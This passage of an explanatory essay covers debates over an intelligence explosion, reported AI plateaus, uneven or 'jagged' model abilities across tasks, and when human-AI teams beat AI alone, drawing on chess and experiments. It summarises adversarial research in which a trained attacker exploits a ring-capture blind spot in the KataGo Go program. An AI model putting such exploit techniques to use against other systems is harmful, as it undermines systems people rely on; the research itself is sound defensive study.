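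The third premise rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold gain. But Chalmers admits that the gains might shrink, from 10 percent to 5 and then to 2.5. If they kept halving, the total gain would be only about 21 percent, far too little for superintelligence.

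Chalmers thought the thesis plausible for human-like intelligence, partly because small differences between people can have large effects. Alan Turing, for example, helped invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Chalmers also accepted that rapid growth in one skill, such as programming, might not improve other skills. But he thought the most likely obstacle was that people or machines would choose not to continue.

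### Chollet's and Thorstad's objections

AI researcher François Chollet rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. His critics most disputed his description of intelligence as "situational skill", according to the blog post *Link (+ scattered notes): Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Humans have used brains that evolved for foraging to do algebra and travel to space, so at least some skill carries over to very different situations.

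According to the passages that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet also argued that bottlenecks and diminishing returns limit self-improving systems to linear or S-curve growth in practice. His main example was civilisation, which already improves itself at what he considered a roughly linear pace. Crivello answers that civilisation's growth has already become exponential.

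This disagreement is partly about how to measure progress. Chollet also wrote that computers were only incrementally more useful than in 1992, despite exponential growth in transistors. A commenter on *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* replied that people tend to experience exponential improvements as linear ones. That is a fair point about users' impressions, but neither it nor a flaw in Chollet's reasoning would show that self-improvement can accelerate. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, explicitly tests only whether Chollet's arguments are valid and doesn't try to make the full case for an explosion.

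In a later post, quoted by Towell in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet compared increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder. Once the ball is nearly spherical, further improvement barely matters. Towell agrees that intelligence isn't a single quantity like height but thinks the rest of the post is mostly wrong. The comparison describes a real kind of ceiling, but it can't show how close intelligence already is to it. Even if an AI used its information no better than a person does, it could do more by working faster, remembering more and running as many copies of itself.

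Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that its growth will then keep accelerating until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He objects that Chalmers's example of Turing comes from one early moment in computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high through many generations. Turing also had a special gift for design. Some of his contemporaries were probably more intelligent but unable to design a computer, so greater intelligence doesn't reliably bring greater design ability. Both objections succeed against the example, but they don't show that the proportionality thesis is false.

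Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best circuits grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in compute had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil.

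Ord points out that linear gains in Elo rating mean exponential gains in the odds of winning, which weakens the evidence from chess and Go. This doesn't refute the evidence from weather forecasts. But as Thorstad insists, exponential growth in a measure supports the case for an intelligence explosion only if design ability grows along with it.

A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy considers what would happen if machine design had returns like those in chess. If the speed of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, intelligence after T years grows like T × log T, barely faster than linear growth. The author finds such returns very plausible for machine design but doesn't claim to know.

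Even growth that slow has no ceiling. Most of these objections are to explosive growth, but AI could surpass people without it. Thorstad calculates that intelligence doubling every two years would grow a thousandfold in twenty years. He considers this too slow for the kind of explosion he discusses, but it would be more than enough to transform most people's work.

### What happened after people announced a wall

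In November 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5 to a disappointed reception, Cal Newport asked in the *New Yorker*, *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a good way to check these claims because it has no maximum score. Epoch AI scores OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) at 142.3, GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) at 167. Scores rose by about 12 points a year between the first two models and about 16 points a year between the last two. Epoch puts the trend since 2024 at 14 or 15 points a year, so GPT-5 may have been slightly below it, but progress did not level off in either interval.

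The change was much larger on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard math problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5 percent when the test launched in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had meanwhile corrected the problems and reduced their number from 50 to 43. Errors had affected 42 percent of problems across the whole FrontierMath collection. If the share was similar in Tier 4, a perfect model could still have scored well over half on the original set, so the corrections can't explain most of the rise. The top score can now rise by only 2.4 more points, so future results on this test will look nearly flat however much models improve.

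Sutskever may have been right that pretraining was nearing a ceiling, but companies went on to get much of their progress from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason for longer before answering. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that treat a slowdown in one method, or one disappointing product, as a limit on AI in general.

In November 2025, El Louadi made the broader claim that every experiment designed to test self-improvement had produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then quickly levelled off. That was too strong even then, because the Darwin Gödel Machine had already made large gains over many cycles. But that system did not change its underlying model, so his observation that people had conceived the major new architectures is harder to dismiss.

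None of these misses shows that AI has no ceiling. In the logistic example with a ceiling of 1,000, someone could have announced a plateau in years two, four and six and been wrong each time, even though the ceiling was there from the start. Progress since 2024 also depended on fast-growing spending and compute, and could slow if they stopped growing.

Predictions of runaway progress have a poor record too. Chalmers noted that Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 and that Yudkowsky, in an essay he later disowned, expected a singularity by 2021.

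## Why AI is far better at some tasks and worse at others

A single index of capability averages over many skills, but AI's ability varies unusually widely from one skill to another. In 2026, a model solved nearly all of a set of very hard mathematics problems, while METR's researchers found nothing useful in the AI evaluations that models had designed for them. People call AI jagged because it is far better than humans at some tasks and worse at others that look no harder.

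### Jagged, specialised or unreliable

Jaggedness, or uneven ability across tasks, is more confusing than ordinary specialisation. People know in advance that a chess program can't book a flight, and they don't expect a surgeon to be able to repair a car. Language models are harder to judge because they accept almost any request and their failures don't match what people find difficult.

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) defines jaggedness relative to people. Nobody is equally good at everything, so the paper compares a model with a large group of people, task by task. A model counts as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses match the group's, or if it beats the group by the same margin on every task.

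Being unreliable on one task is different from being jagged across tasks. Suppose two models each answer 90 percent of questions correctly. The unreliable one makes random mistakes on a tenth of questions of every kind, while the jagged one is always right on nine kinds of question and always wrong on the tenth. Asking three times and taking the majority answer raises the unreliable model to 97 percent but leaves the jagged one at 90. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) adds that users can rarely predict where a model will fail. A small change in wording can turn a correct answer into a confident mistake, so someone who knows a model's average accuracy still doesn't know which answers to check.

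*GENSTRAT* (2026) measures local jaggedness in strategy games, which is how much better or worse a model does at a game than at similar games. It predicts how well the model should play each game from five measured properties of the game, then compares that prediction with the model's actual strength. Some of the difference is noise from a limited number of matches, so the formula subtracts it to get the local jaggedness.

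### Consultants with GPT-4, and a hole in Go

The term "jagged frontier" comes from a 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues at the Boston Consulting Group. They randomly gave some of 758 consultants access to GPT-4. On 18 tasks about inventing and launching a product, consultants with GPT-4 finished 12 percent more tasks, worked 25 percent faster and produced work that graders scored about 40 percent higher. But on a business case that required combining a spreadsheet with details from interviews, they were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. The case was about as difficult as the other tasks, as *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out, so the consultants could not tell from its difficulty that using GPT-4 would make them less accurate.

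The experiment measured consultants using GPT-4, so some of their errors came from trusting a wrong answer they might have avoided on their own. The researchers also chose the business case because they expected GPT-4 to fail at it, so the result shows that such tasks existed in 2023 but not how common they were. GPT-4 is also now several generations old.

Even a system far better than any human at a task can have a weakness that an amateur can exploit. In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues took a fixed copy of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and trained another program solely to beat it. The attacker didn't play Go well in general, yet it won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo. Its main trick is to lure KataGo into building a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then slowly surround the ring and capture it. KataGo rates the ring as safe until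 it can no longer be saved. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games with it, without computer help during play.

In 2024, several of the same researchers tested three defenses against the trick: training the program on positions that contain such rings, training it repeatedly against new attackers, and giving it a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring.

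Poor checking can't explain this weakness, because a computer can tell who won a game of Go perfectly and with almost no computation. A likelier cause is that in self-play a program mostly practises positions that strong programs reach, which seldom include rings like these. An opponent who deliberately looks for positions the program hasn't practised can find them.

### Gaps that remained in 2026

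Current models do much better than GPT-4, but they still have odd weaknesses. A safety report cited in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) lists trouble with some forms of counting, spatial reasoning and recovery from errors in longer tasks. In an interview for Sana Labs' *Ethan Mollick*, Mollick says AI is also weak at long-form fiction because it writes in clichés, handles plot badly and avoids letting anything bad happen to its characters.

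Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, measured such differences with parts of a standard adult intelligence test. Six older models, including GPT-4o, all ranked above 99 percent of people in working memory. Five of the six ranked below 99 percent of people in perceptual reasoning, which involves puzzles with shapes and pictures. The researchers then wrote harder versions of the subtests and gave them to six successive Gemini models. These are the shares of correct answers for three of the models:

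| Subtest | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 95.7% | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| Algebra puzzles in words | 46.2% | 89.7% | 97.4% |
| Algebra puzzles in pictures | 30.8% | 69.2% | 97.4% |
| Completing a visual pattern | 28.9% | 62.2% | 80.0% |
| Spotting what a picture lacks | 53.1% | 63.3% | 79.6% |

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues conclude that the models' design favours language and that scaling alone may not correct this. Their newest result for algebra puzzles is evidence against that conclusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 points higher when the puzzles were in words than in pictures, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did equally well with both. The two other visual skills still lag, though it is unclear whether they lag behind people's, because the researchers scaled scores on the harder test to models' performance, not people's.

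ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can learn something new on the spot. An agent must explore unfamiliar games without instructions, infer their rules and goals, and plan what to do (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). People can solve all of the games, but the best model scored 0.5 percent when the ARC Prize foundation released the test in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra received very different scores with two different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

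| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| What the model keeps between steps | Notes that it chooses to carry forward | Its hidden reasoning, with long conversations condensed |
| Score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Cost of the run | $26,000 | $19,000 |

The adapter mattered more than extra reasoning. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7 percent in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Once the software retained Sol's reasoning from step to step, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

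Much of what looked like an inability to learn was therefore forgetting, which ordinary software fixed. But the adapter doesn't explain all of the progress. In the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 percent and Astra, the newer model, scored 62.7. Many reports compared Sol's 7.8 percent with Astra's 99.9, which came from a different harness. Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. ARC-AGI-3 was a clear example of a task that people find easy and AI did badly, but AI caught up in about six months.

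### Why some skills run ahead

People judge how hard a task is by how much effort it takes them, which is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. Morris and colleagues cite the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 observation that computers need relatively little computation for high-level reasoning and far more for perception. Seeing and moving feel effortless to people because these abilities evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while algebra feels difficult because it is recent.

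A system also gets good at what it can practise. Helen Toner's October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, starts with how easily results can be checked, which limits any system that learns from its own output. Mathematics and code are easy to check. Planning a child's summer is less intellectually demanding, but no program can score how well a parent has fitted together day camps, sleepaway camps, reviews and friends' plans.

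Slow feedback has a similar effect even when the eventual result is clear. A test suite that takes one minute to run can score about half a million attempts a year on a single machine. If a business strategy takes two years to produce a result, the market may have changed by then.

Data is also far more plentiful for some jobs than for others. A codebase is already text, so a programmer can hand all of it to a model. Toner contrasts this with the job of a colleague who manages research grants at Georgetown University, which involves several awkward computer systems, guidance documents that may be out of date, and knowing whom to phone when a form won't go through. Much of that knowledge isn't in any file. Someone could build a system for this one office, but Toner expects they would have to start again for the next one.

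A new employee picks up such things over the first few months. Current models don't learn this way, because using a model leaves its weights unchanged. Software can save notes and past conversations, and ARC-AGI-3 shows how much this can help within a game. It is much less clear that notes can replace the judgement a person builds over several years in a job. In *The Shape of AI*, a December 2025 essay on One Useful Thing, Mollick treats the lack of lasting memory as a major source of jaggedness and warns that it may be harder to fix than researchers expect.

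Toner adds two causes that have little to do with intelligence. The first is that some work involves opponents. A scientist's assistant can assume that everyone wants it to succeed, but a customer-service agent on the open web will meet people trying to trick it. The attacks on KataGo show how even a very strong system can fail against a determined opponent. The second is that some work is physical, including some that looks purely mental. An experienced chemist could advise a younger colleague by video call, but would draw on decades of building and mending equipment by hand.

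### A loop that speeds up only some skills

Many AI research tasks have results that are easy to check, so self-improvement may most improve the skills AI is already best at. In their model, Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability (skill at improving algorithms) from broad capability (what the wider economy uses). Better algorithms raise both, but only narrow capability helps improve the algorithms further.

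Three quantities decide what happens:

- s is the percentage by which the speed of discovery rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 percent. It depends only on narrow capability.
- b is the percentage by which broad capability rises when efficiency rises by 1 percent.
- q is the percentage by which b itself changes when efficiency rises by 1 percent. It is negative if better algorithms help the wider economy less and less.

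Efficiency accelerates if s is greater than 1, as in the simpler model with one kind of capability. The growth rate of broad capability is b times the growth rate of efficiency. When efficiency rises by 1 percent, its own growth rate changes by s − 1 percent and b changes by q percent. Broad capability therefore accelerates only if the two changes add up to more than zero:

s + q > 1

Suppose s is 1.1 and q is −0.3. The loop then behaves like this, with each quantity starting at 1:

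| Doublings of efficiency | Growth rate of efficiency | b | Growth rate of broad capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.41 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

After ten doublings, algorithms improve twice as fast as they did at the start, while broad capability grows a quarter as fast as it did then. If q stayed at −0.3, broad capability could never exceed about 28 times its starting level, however efficient the algorithms became. The same systems could therefore have both an intelligence explosion and a plateau, with the plateau in the skills most employers pay for.

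A shortage of data for other practical skills could make q negative. Cunningham and colleagues find it plausible that AI would pull ahead at optimising algorithms, since computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems. They also call the clean split between optimising algorithms and other skills a strong simplification. Faster progress in optimising algorithms would probably spread to other easily checked work, such as coding in general and many parts of mathematics, so it would still affect the real economy, though very unevenly.

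Nobody has measured q for broad capability. Cunningham and colleagues guess that the equivalent figure for capability on the Epoch index is near zero, because scores are nearly linear in the logarithm of training compute. This is reassuring about skills that benchmarks cover, but we can infer little from it about the grants office.

Gains could reach the lagging skills in several ways. Some discoveries improve learning itself. For example, a method that let models remember what they did last week would help with writing grants as much as with writing code. Revenue from coding can also pay for recording how people do other jobs. Researchers can make vague tasks checkable, for example by training a model to grade business plans, though this is limited by how well the model judges them.

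Companies also deliberately try to fix weaknesses. Mollick calls the one problem that holds back a whole system a "reverse salient", a term he borrows from Thomas Hughes, a historian of electrical systems. Mollick's example is slides. Models could already summarise a book well, but they had to build a presentation by writing code, and the results were dull. AI-made presentations improved suddenly when Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro became good enough to draw each slide as a picture, although models had been able to do the intellectual work for over a year.

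### Whether the unevenness shrinks

AI can pass people at everything without becoming any less uneven. Suppose people score 100 on two skills, and an AI scores 300 on one and 50 on the other. If both of the AI's scores quadruple, they reach 1,200 and 200. The higher score is still six times the lower one, but the AI now beats people at both skills. Mollick attributes this view to the writer Tomas Pueyo, who expects AI to overtake people even at its weaker skills because human ability stays roughly fixed. Mollick replies that AI may be too weak at some tasks to ever do everything people do.

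Morris and colleagues propose an index to measure whether AI's unevenness across tasks is shrinking. For each task, they work out how many standard deviations the model is above or below the human average, and cap the result at a chosen limit such as 3. The index is the standard deviation of these numbers across tasks, so zero means no unevenness. In an illustration with one mathematics test and one visual reasoning test, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 1.02 below it in visual reasoning, which gives an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro was above the human average in both, by 2.29 in mathematics and 0.47 in visual reasoning, and the index fell to 0.91.

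Much of this fall was unavoidable once the visual score rose. The mathematics test has 15 questions and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 14.25, so even a perfect score would have put it only 2.50 above people. The cap also limits the measured lead, because it counts a model 50 standard deviations ahead the same as one 3 ahead. An index like this will tend to show AI's performance becoming more even across tasks as it approaches the top of each test.

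The results from successive Gemini models have the same problem. Between Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the accuracy gap between vocabulary and visual patterns shrank from 67 percentage points to 19. But vocabulary mistakes fell from 8 to 1 in 184 questions, while pattern mistakes fell from 32 to 9 in 45, so the failure rate on patterns rose from 16 times the vocabulary rate to 37 times. That increase is unreliable, because one more vocabulary mistake by Gemini 3.1 Pro would bring the 37 down to 18. Both skills have clearly improved, but these results don't establish that they have converged.

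People who expect the gaps to close often point out that scores on different benchmarks rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median correlation of 0.68 or 0.79 between pairs of benchmarks, depending on whether both belong to the same category. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that comparing models released years apart raises the figure, because such models differ in almost every ability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds one large common factor and perhaps a small second one, which distinguishes models that are good at long, independent tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics from other models. Other researchers have found three factors, according to the *ADELE technical blog*.

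A high correlation is good evidence that something general improves, but it doesn't measure the gap between skills. If successive models score 60, 75 and 90 on chemistry and 10, 25 and 40 on puzzles, the correlation is perfect, but the gap stays at 50 points.

Tests that include people are more informative. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) sorts benchmarks into four skills and places people of different levels on the same scales. At the end of August 2026, it placed AI above every level of human expertise in scientific knowledge and about equal to skilled generalists at long practical tasks. In abstract puzzles, AI had probably passed the average person but trailed experts. The index projects that, if recent trends continue, AI will pass a committee of experts at the practical tasks by mid-2027 and the best individuals at puzzles by mid-2028.

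These dates are uncertain because scores exist for only 6 percent of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark, and four of ten runs of the analysis placed the human levels differently. In those four runs, AI was still below the average person at puzzles. AI's lead in science also depends heavily on recall, since the benchmarks reward factual knowledge of every part of a field, which no individual has.

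The broadest evidence from ordinary work suggests that AI is improving steadily at almost all of it. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers whether a manager would accept AI output without changes on 6,648 tasks from a US government list of job tasks. Across 41 models, 60 percent of answers passed, ranging from 50 percent in legal work to 69 percent in installation, maintenance and repair. Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks. Mertens and colleagues project that 88 to 97 percent of answers will pass by 2030 if progress continues at its recent pace, which they regard as a fast scenario.

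The study's sample leaves out many of AI's likely weak spots. It includes only tasks with a substantial text component, and GPT-4 had first removed any for which a language model seemed unlikely to save at least a tenth of the time. Repair work can therefore rank highest, because the sample covers its paperwork but not the hands-on repairs. The results also show some sign of jaggedness. AI was only about 7 percentage points less likely to pass a task that takes people ten times as long, so length, usually a fair sign of difficulty for people, barely predicts where AI fails. The failures could be random slips or tasks that a given model always gets wrong, and the study wasn't designed to distinguish between them.

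Andrej Karpathy, who helped popularise the idea of jaggedness, has a more general objection to the evidence from tests. In a review of 2025, he argued that reinforcement learning rapidly improves abilities at and around tasks whose results a program can verify. Benchmarks are almost by definition such tasks, so companies can train on similar problems until their models' scores no longer show the weakness. Models would then beat hard benchmarks within months, as they did with FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3, even if the skills that no benchmark covers hardly improved. Keeping a benchmark's problems secret protects against memorised answers but only partly against this kind of training, because companies can still use similar problems.

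Relying on any particular AI weakness is nevertheless risky. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* recommends retesting each new model on everything earlier models failed, because abilities missing from one generation have often appeared in the next. Mollick expects more sudden advances of this kind, each leaving new gaps where people are needed. Even one remaining gap can matter a good deal. In a study he describes, GPT-4.1 redid 12 medical literature reviews in two days, a job that would normally take about 12 years of work, and was more accurate than the human reviewers. It couldn't email authors to ask for unpublished data, though that ability would be easy to add. This limitation and missing supplementary files accounted for less than 1 percent of the errors in the reviews, but someone still had to deal with them.

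There is good evidence that gaps in short, checkable tasks close quickly once companies work on them. For slow, physical or undocumented work there is much less evidence either way, and *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) describes the systematic study of jaggedness as at an early stage. Toner accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all things. She doubts that it will get there as many in the field assume, by automating its own research and then removing its remaining weaknesses. Automated researchers could work on those weaknesses, but they would still have to let a system run the grants office for a while to find out whether a change had made it better at the job.

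## When a person and an AI together beat the AI alone

A person working with an AI can contribute where the AI's ability falls short. But the pair can still do worse than the AI alone, because someone who corrects a few of its mistakes may also replace some of its right answers with wrong ones.

The claim that a person and an AI work well together can mean two things. It can mean that the pair does better than the person alone, which researchers call human augmentation, or that the pair does better than either alone, which they call complementarity or synergy. Suppose a doctor working alone diagnoses 70 percent of cases correctly, an AI alone diagnoses 90 percent, and the doctor using the AI diagnoses 85 percent. The AI makes the doctor much more accurate, but the AI alone would be more accurate still.

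Where the law or safety requires a person to decide, the right test is augmentation, which means checking whether a person with AI does better than a person alone. But this test can't show whether the person improves on what the AI would do alone. An experiment can show that only if it also measures the AI working alone, and most don't.

### When overriding the AI helps

Suppose the AI answers first, and a person then either keeps its answer or sets it aside and works out her own. Overriding helps when she replaces a wrong answer with a right one and hurts when she does the reverse. If both answers are right, or both wrong, overriding changes nothing. The pair therefore beats the AI only if she corrects more errors than she spoils right answers:

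gain over the AI = (1 − a) × d × h − a × s × (1 − h)

- a is the share of questions the AI answers correctly.
- d is the share of the AI's errors that she overrides.
- s is the share of its correct answers that she overrides.
- h is the chance that her own answer is right, which for now doesn't depend on whether the AI's is.

A person who is right 80 percent of the time can improve on an AI that is right 90 percent of the time if she overrides half of its errors and 5 percent of its correct answers. In 1,000 questions, the AI makes 100 errors. She overrides 50 of them and gets 40 right. She also overrides 45 of the AI's 900 correct answers and gets 9 of those wrong. Together they get 31 more answers right than the AI alone, a gain of about 3 percentage points.

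With a better AI, the same person does harm:

| AI alone | Errors corrected per 1,000 | Right answers spoiled per 1,000 | The pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 8 | 87.2% |
| 90% | 40 | 9 | 93.1% |
| 95% | 20 | 9.5 | 96.1% |
| 99% | 4 | 9.9 | 98.4% |

When the AI is right 99 percent of the time, its accuracy with her help is about 0.6 percentage points lower than its accuracy alone. She improves on the AI's accuracy only when it is below about 97.6 percent. Her own accuracy keeps rising as the AI improves, from 80 percent alone to over 98 percent with the best AI, so a study that compared her only with her unaided results would show a growing benefit.

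With the 99 percent AI, leaving more correct answers alone helps more than catching more errors, because correct answers outnumber errors by 99 to 1. If she overrode all of the AI's errors instead of half, she would correct 8 but still spoil 9.9, so the pair would do worse than the AI alone. If she still overrode half of the errors but only 1 percent of the correct answers, she would correct 4 and spoil 2, and the pair would be ahead by 0.2 points.

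The gain also depends on whether she knows different things from the AI. If both learned from the same textbooks, they may miss the same cases. Suppose she is still right 80 percent of the time overall, but only 20 percent of the time when the AI is wrong. With the AI that is right 90 percent of the time, the gain shrinks from 3.1 points to 0.4.

A doctor can improve on an AI that is right 99 percent of the time if she has information the AI lacks. Suppose the AI makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases, and five of them are among 20 patients whose records omit something she knows. If she decides those 20 cases, gets 95 percent of them right and leaves the rest to the AI, she makes one error instead of the AI's five. Together they are right in 99.4 percent of all cases, even if she would have done very badly on the other 980.

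Counting errors equally can also be misleading. When she works with the 99-percent-accurate AI, she introduces about two and a half errors for each one she corrects. Her changes could still be worthwhile if the errors she corrects are missed cancers and those she introduces are unnecessary second scans.

### Human-computer teams in chess

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that can beat them. In May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. Kasparov then introduced Advanced Chess, in which each player consults a chess engine (a program that analyses positions) but chooses the moves. He and Veselin Topalov tied the first match 3–3 in León, Spain, in June 1998. Both sides had a person and a computer, so the match couldn't show whether the combination was stronger than a computer alone.

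Freestyle chess tournaments could test whether a person and a computer together beat a computer alone, because they admitted people, computers and any mixture of the two. The entrants in a June 2005 online tournament included two Hydra machines, which ran on special chess hardware with 16 and 32 processors, and several grandmasters using computers. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) called the Hydra machines' early exit the shock of the event. Another machine got further without human help, but according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*, a grandmaster with a weaker computer completely outclassed it.

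The winners were two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, rated 1685 and 1398. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that they used three computers and four commercial engines, and won the final 2½–1½ against a grandmaster and another strong player who also had computers. Some of their opponents were rated about 1,000 points higher. Without computers, a lead that large gives the higher-rated player odds of about 300 to 1.

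The amateurs were probably better at running the engines, for example at comparing the engines' suggestions and deciding which moves to analyze for longer. They can hardly have owed their advantage to their knowledge of chess. Four games are too few to show who was stronger, but the pair had also come through the qualifier and every earlier round, so luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

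The value of a human partner soon began to fade. In June 2007, a 32-processor machine playing alone finished first in the sixth tournament's qualifying event, as ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reports. By 2013, the economist Tyler Cowen and others struggled to see any major advantage in adding a person to an engine. In a 2017 freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes, an engine came first and the best human-computer team came third. That year, Kasparov was still confident that a team with the right operator could beat the best machine.

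Correspondence chess gives people much more time to contribute. Players can think about a move for days or weeks, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use engines. Its results tables for *World Championship 18 Final*, *World Championship 24 Final* and *World Championship 29 Final*, together with reports on the two most recent finals to finish, show how rare wins have become even for champions:

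| World final | Games the champion played | Games the champion won |
|---|---|---|
| 18th | 14 | 8 |
| 24th | 16 | 6 |
| 29th | 16 | 3 |
| 32nd (2020–2022) | 16 | 2 |
| 33rd (2022–2025) | 16 | 1 |

Even the last few wins had little to do with skill at chess. Jon Edwards won the 32nd final, but according to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), one of his two victories came from an opponent's apparent clerical error and the other from a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Excluding games like these leaves 120, only one of which was won through ordinary play.

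The 33rd final ended with ten champions. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records 126 draws and ten wins, all ten because Aleksandr Dronov, the winner of the 29th final, died during the event. By the time of Tani's 2026 report, players had finished 54 percent of the games in the 34th final, all of them draws. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that draws now make up about 98 percent of games in many correspondence tournaments, and describes a trial of a scoring system that awards more points for some draws than for others.

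Edwards had earlier beaten other players' engines by recognising positions that the engines misjudged. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), he describes a game in which engines of the time recommended castling because it led to an endgame with an extra pawn, but the opponent could have drawn that endgame by setting up a blockade. Edwards found a different move, which led to an endgame he could win. Like the doctor with the 20 unusual patients, he didn't need to calculate better than the engine.

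Newer engines, which use neural networks, have left few such positions. In the 32nd final, Edwards tried to outmanoeuvre an opponent over dozens of moves in a position with a fixed pawn structure. It took him 37 moves to force one pawn forward. He believed he could force it further, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, long enough for his opponent to claim a draw. He tried another plan, and the game was drawn.

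In correspondence chess, a human player's preferences can now be a liability. Edwards (2023) warns in *Human Champion of Computer Chess* that playing the Kan Sicilian, his favourite defence as Black, risks a loss. A player who picks such an opening because he enjoys it is replacing the engine's correct move with a worse one.

These draws show that chess has very little room left for improvement, but they don't prove that people add nothing. Chess is probably a draw with perfect play, so even a team that improved on its engine couldn't beat an opponent that made no mistakes. Most other work doesn't have such a low limit on how good the result can be, so a person might keep adding something for longer.

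### Experiments that also test the AI alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence from outside chess. It combines 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. It puts the 370 comparisons from these experiments on a common scale, Hedges' g, by dividing each difference in average performance by the standard deviation of the results. A difference of 0.2 on this scale is small, and 0.5 is medium.

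Pairs of a person and an AI beat people working alone by 0.64, but did 0.23 worse than the better of the two working alone (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). On average, the AI helped people, but letting the stronger of the two work alone would have been better.

When people were better than the AI, the pair beat people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In more than 95 percent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

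They illustrate this with a study that used the same procedure for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate at both tasks, so the difference came from the people. They judged the reviews little better than chance, so they had no good basis for overruling the AI. With the birds, if the person and the AI made mistakes independently, at least one of them would be right about 95 percent of the time. A pair would reach that score if it always knew which answer to trust, and the real pairs scored 90 percent.

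The results also depended on the kind of task. The pairs fell short of the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options, but came out 0.19 ahead when people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image. That gain rests on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. This may be because creative work is easier to divide. A person can decide what a picture should show while the AI fills in the details, whereas in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

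Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference on average, even though both seem designed to help people decide when to override it. Some people accept the AI's suggestions without looking further, so they catch a smaller share of errors. Others distrust it and reject good advice. An explanation may persuade the first group to accept wrong answers as well as right ones.

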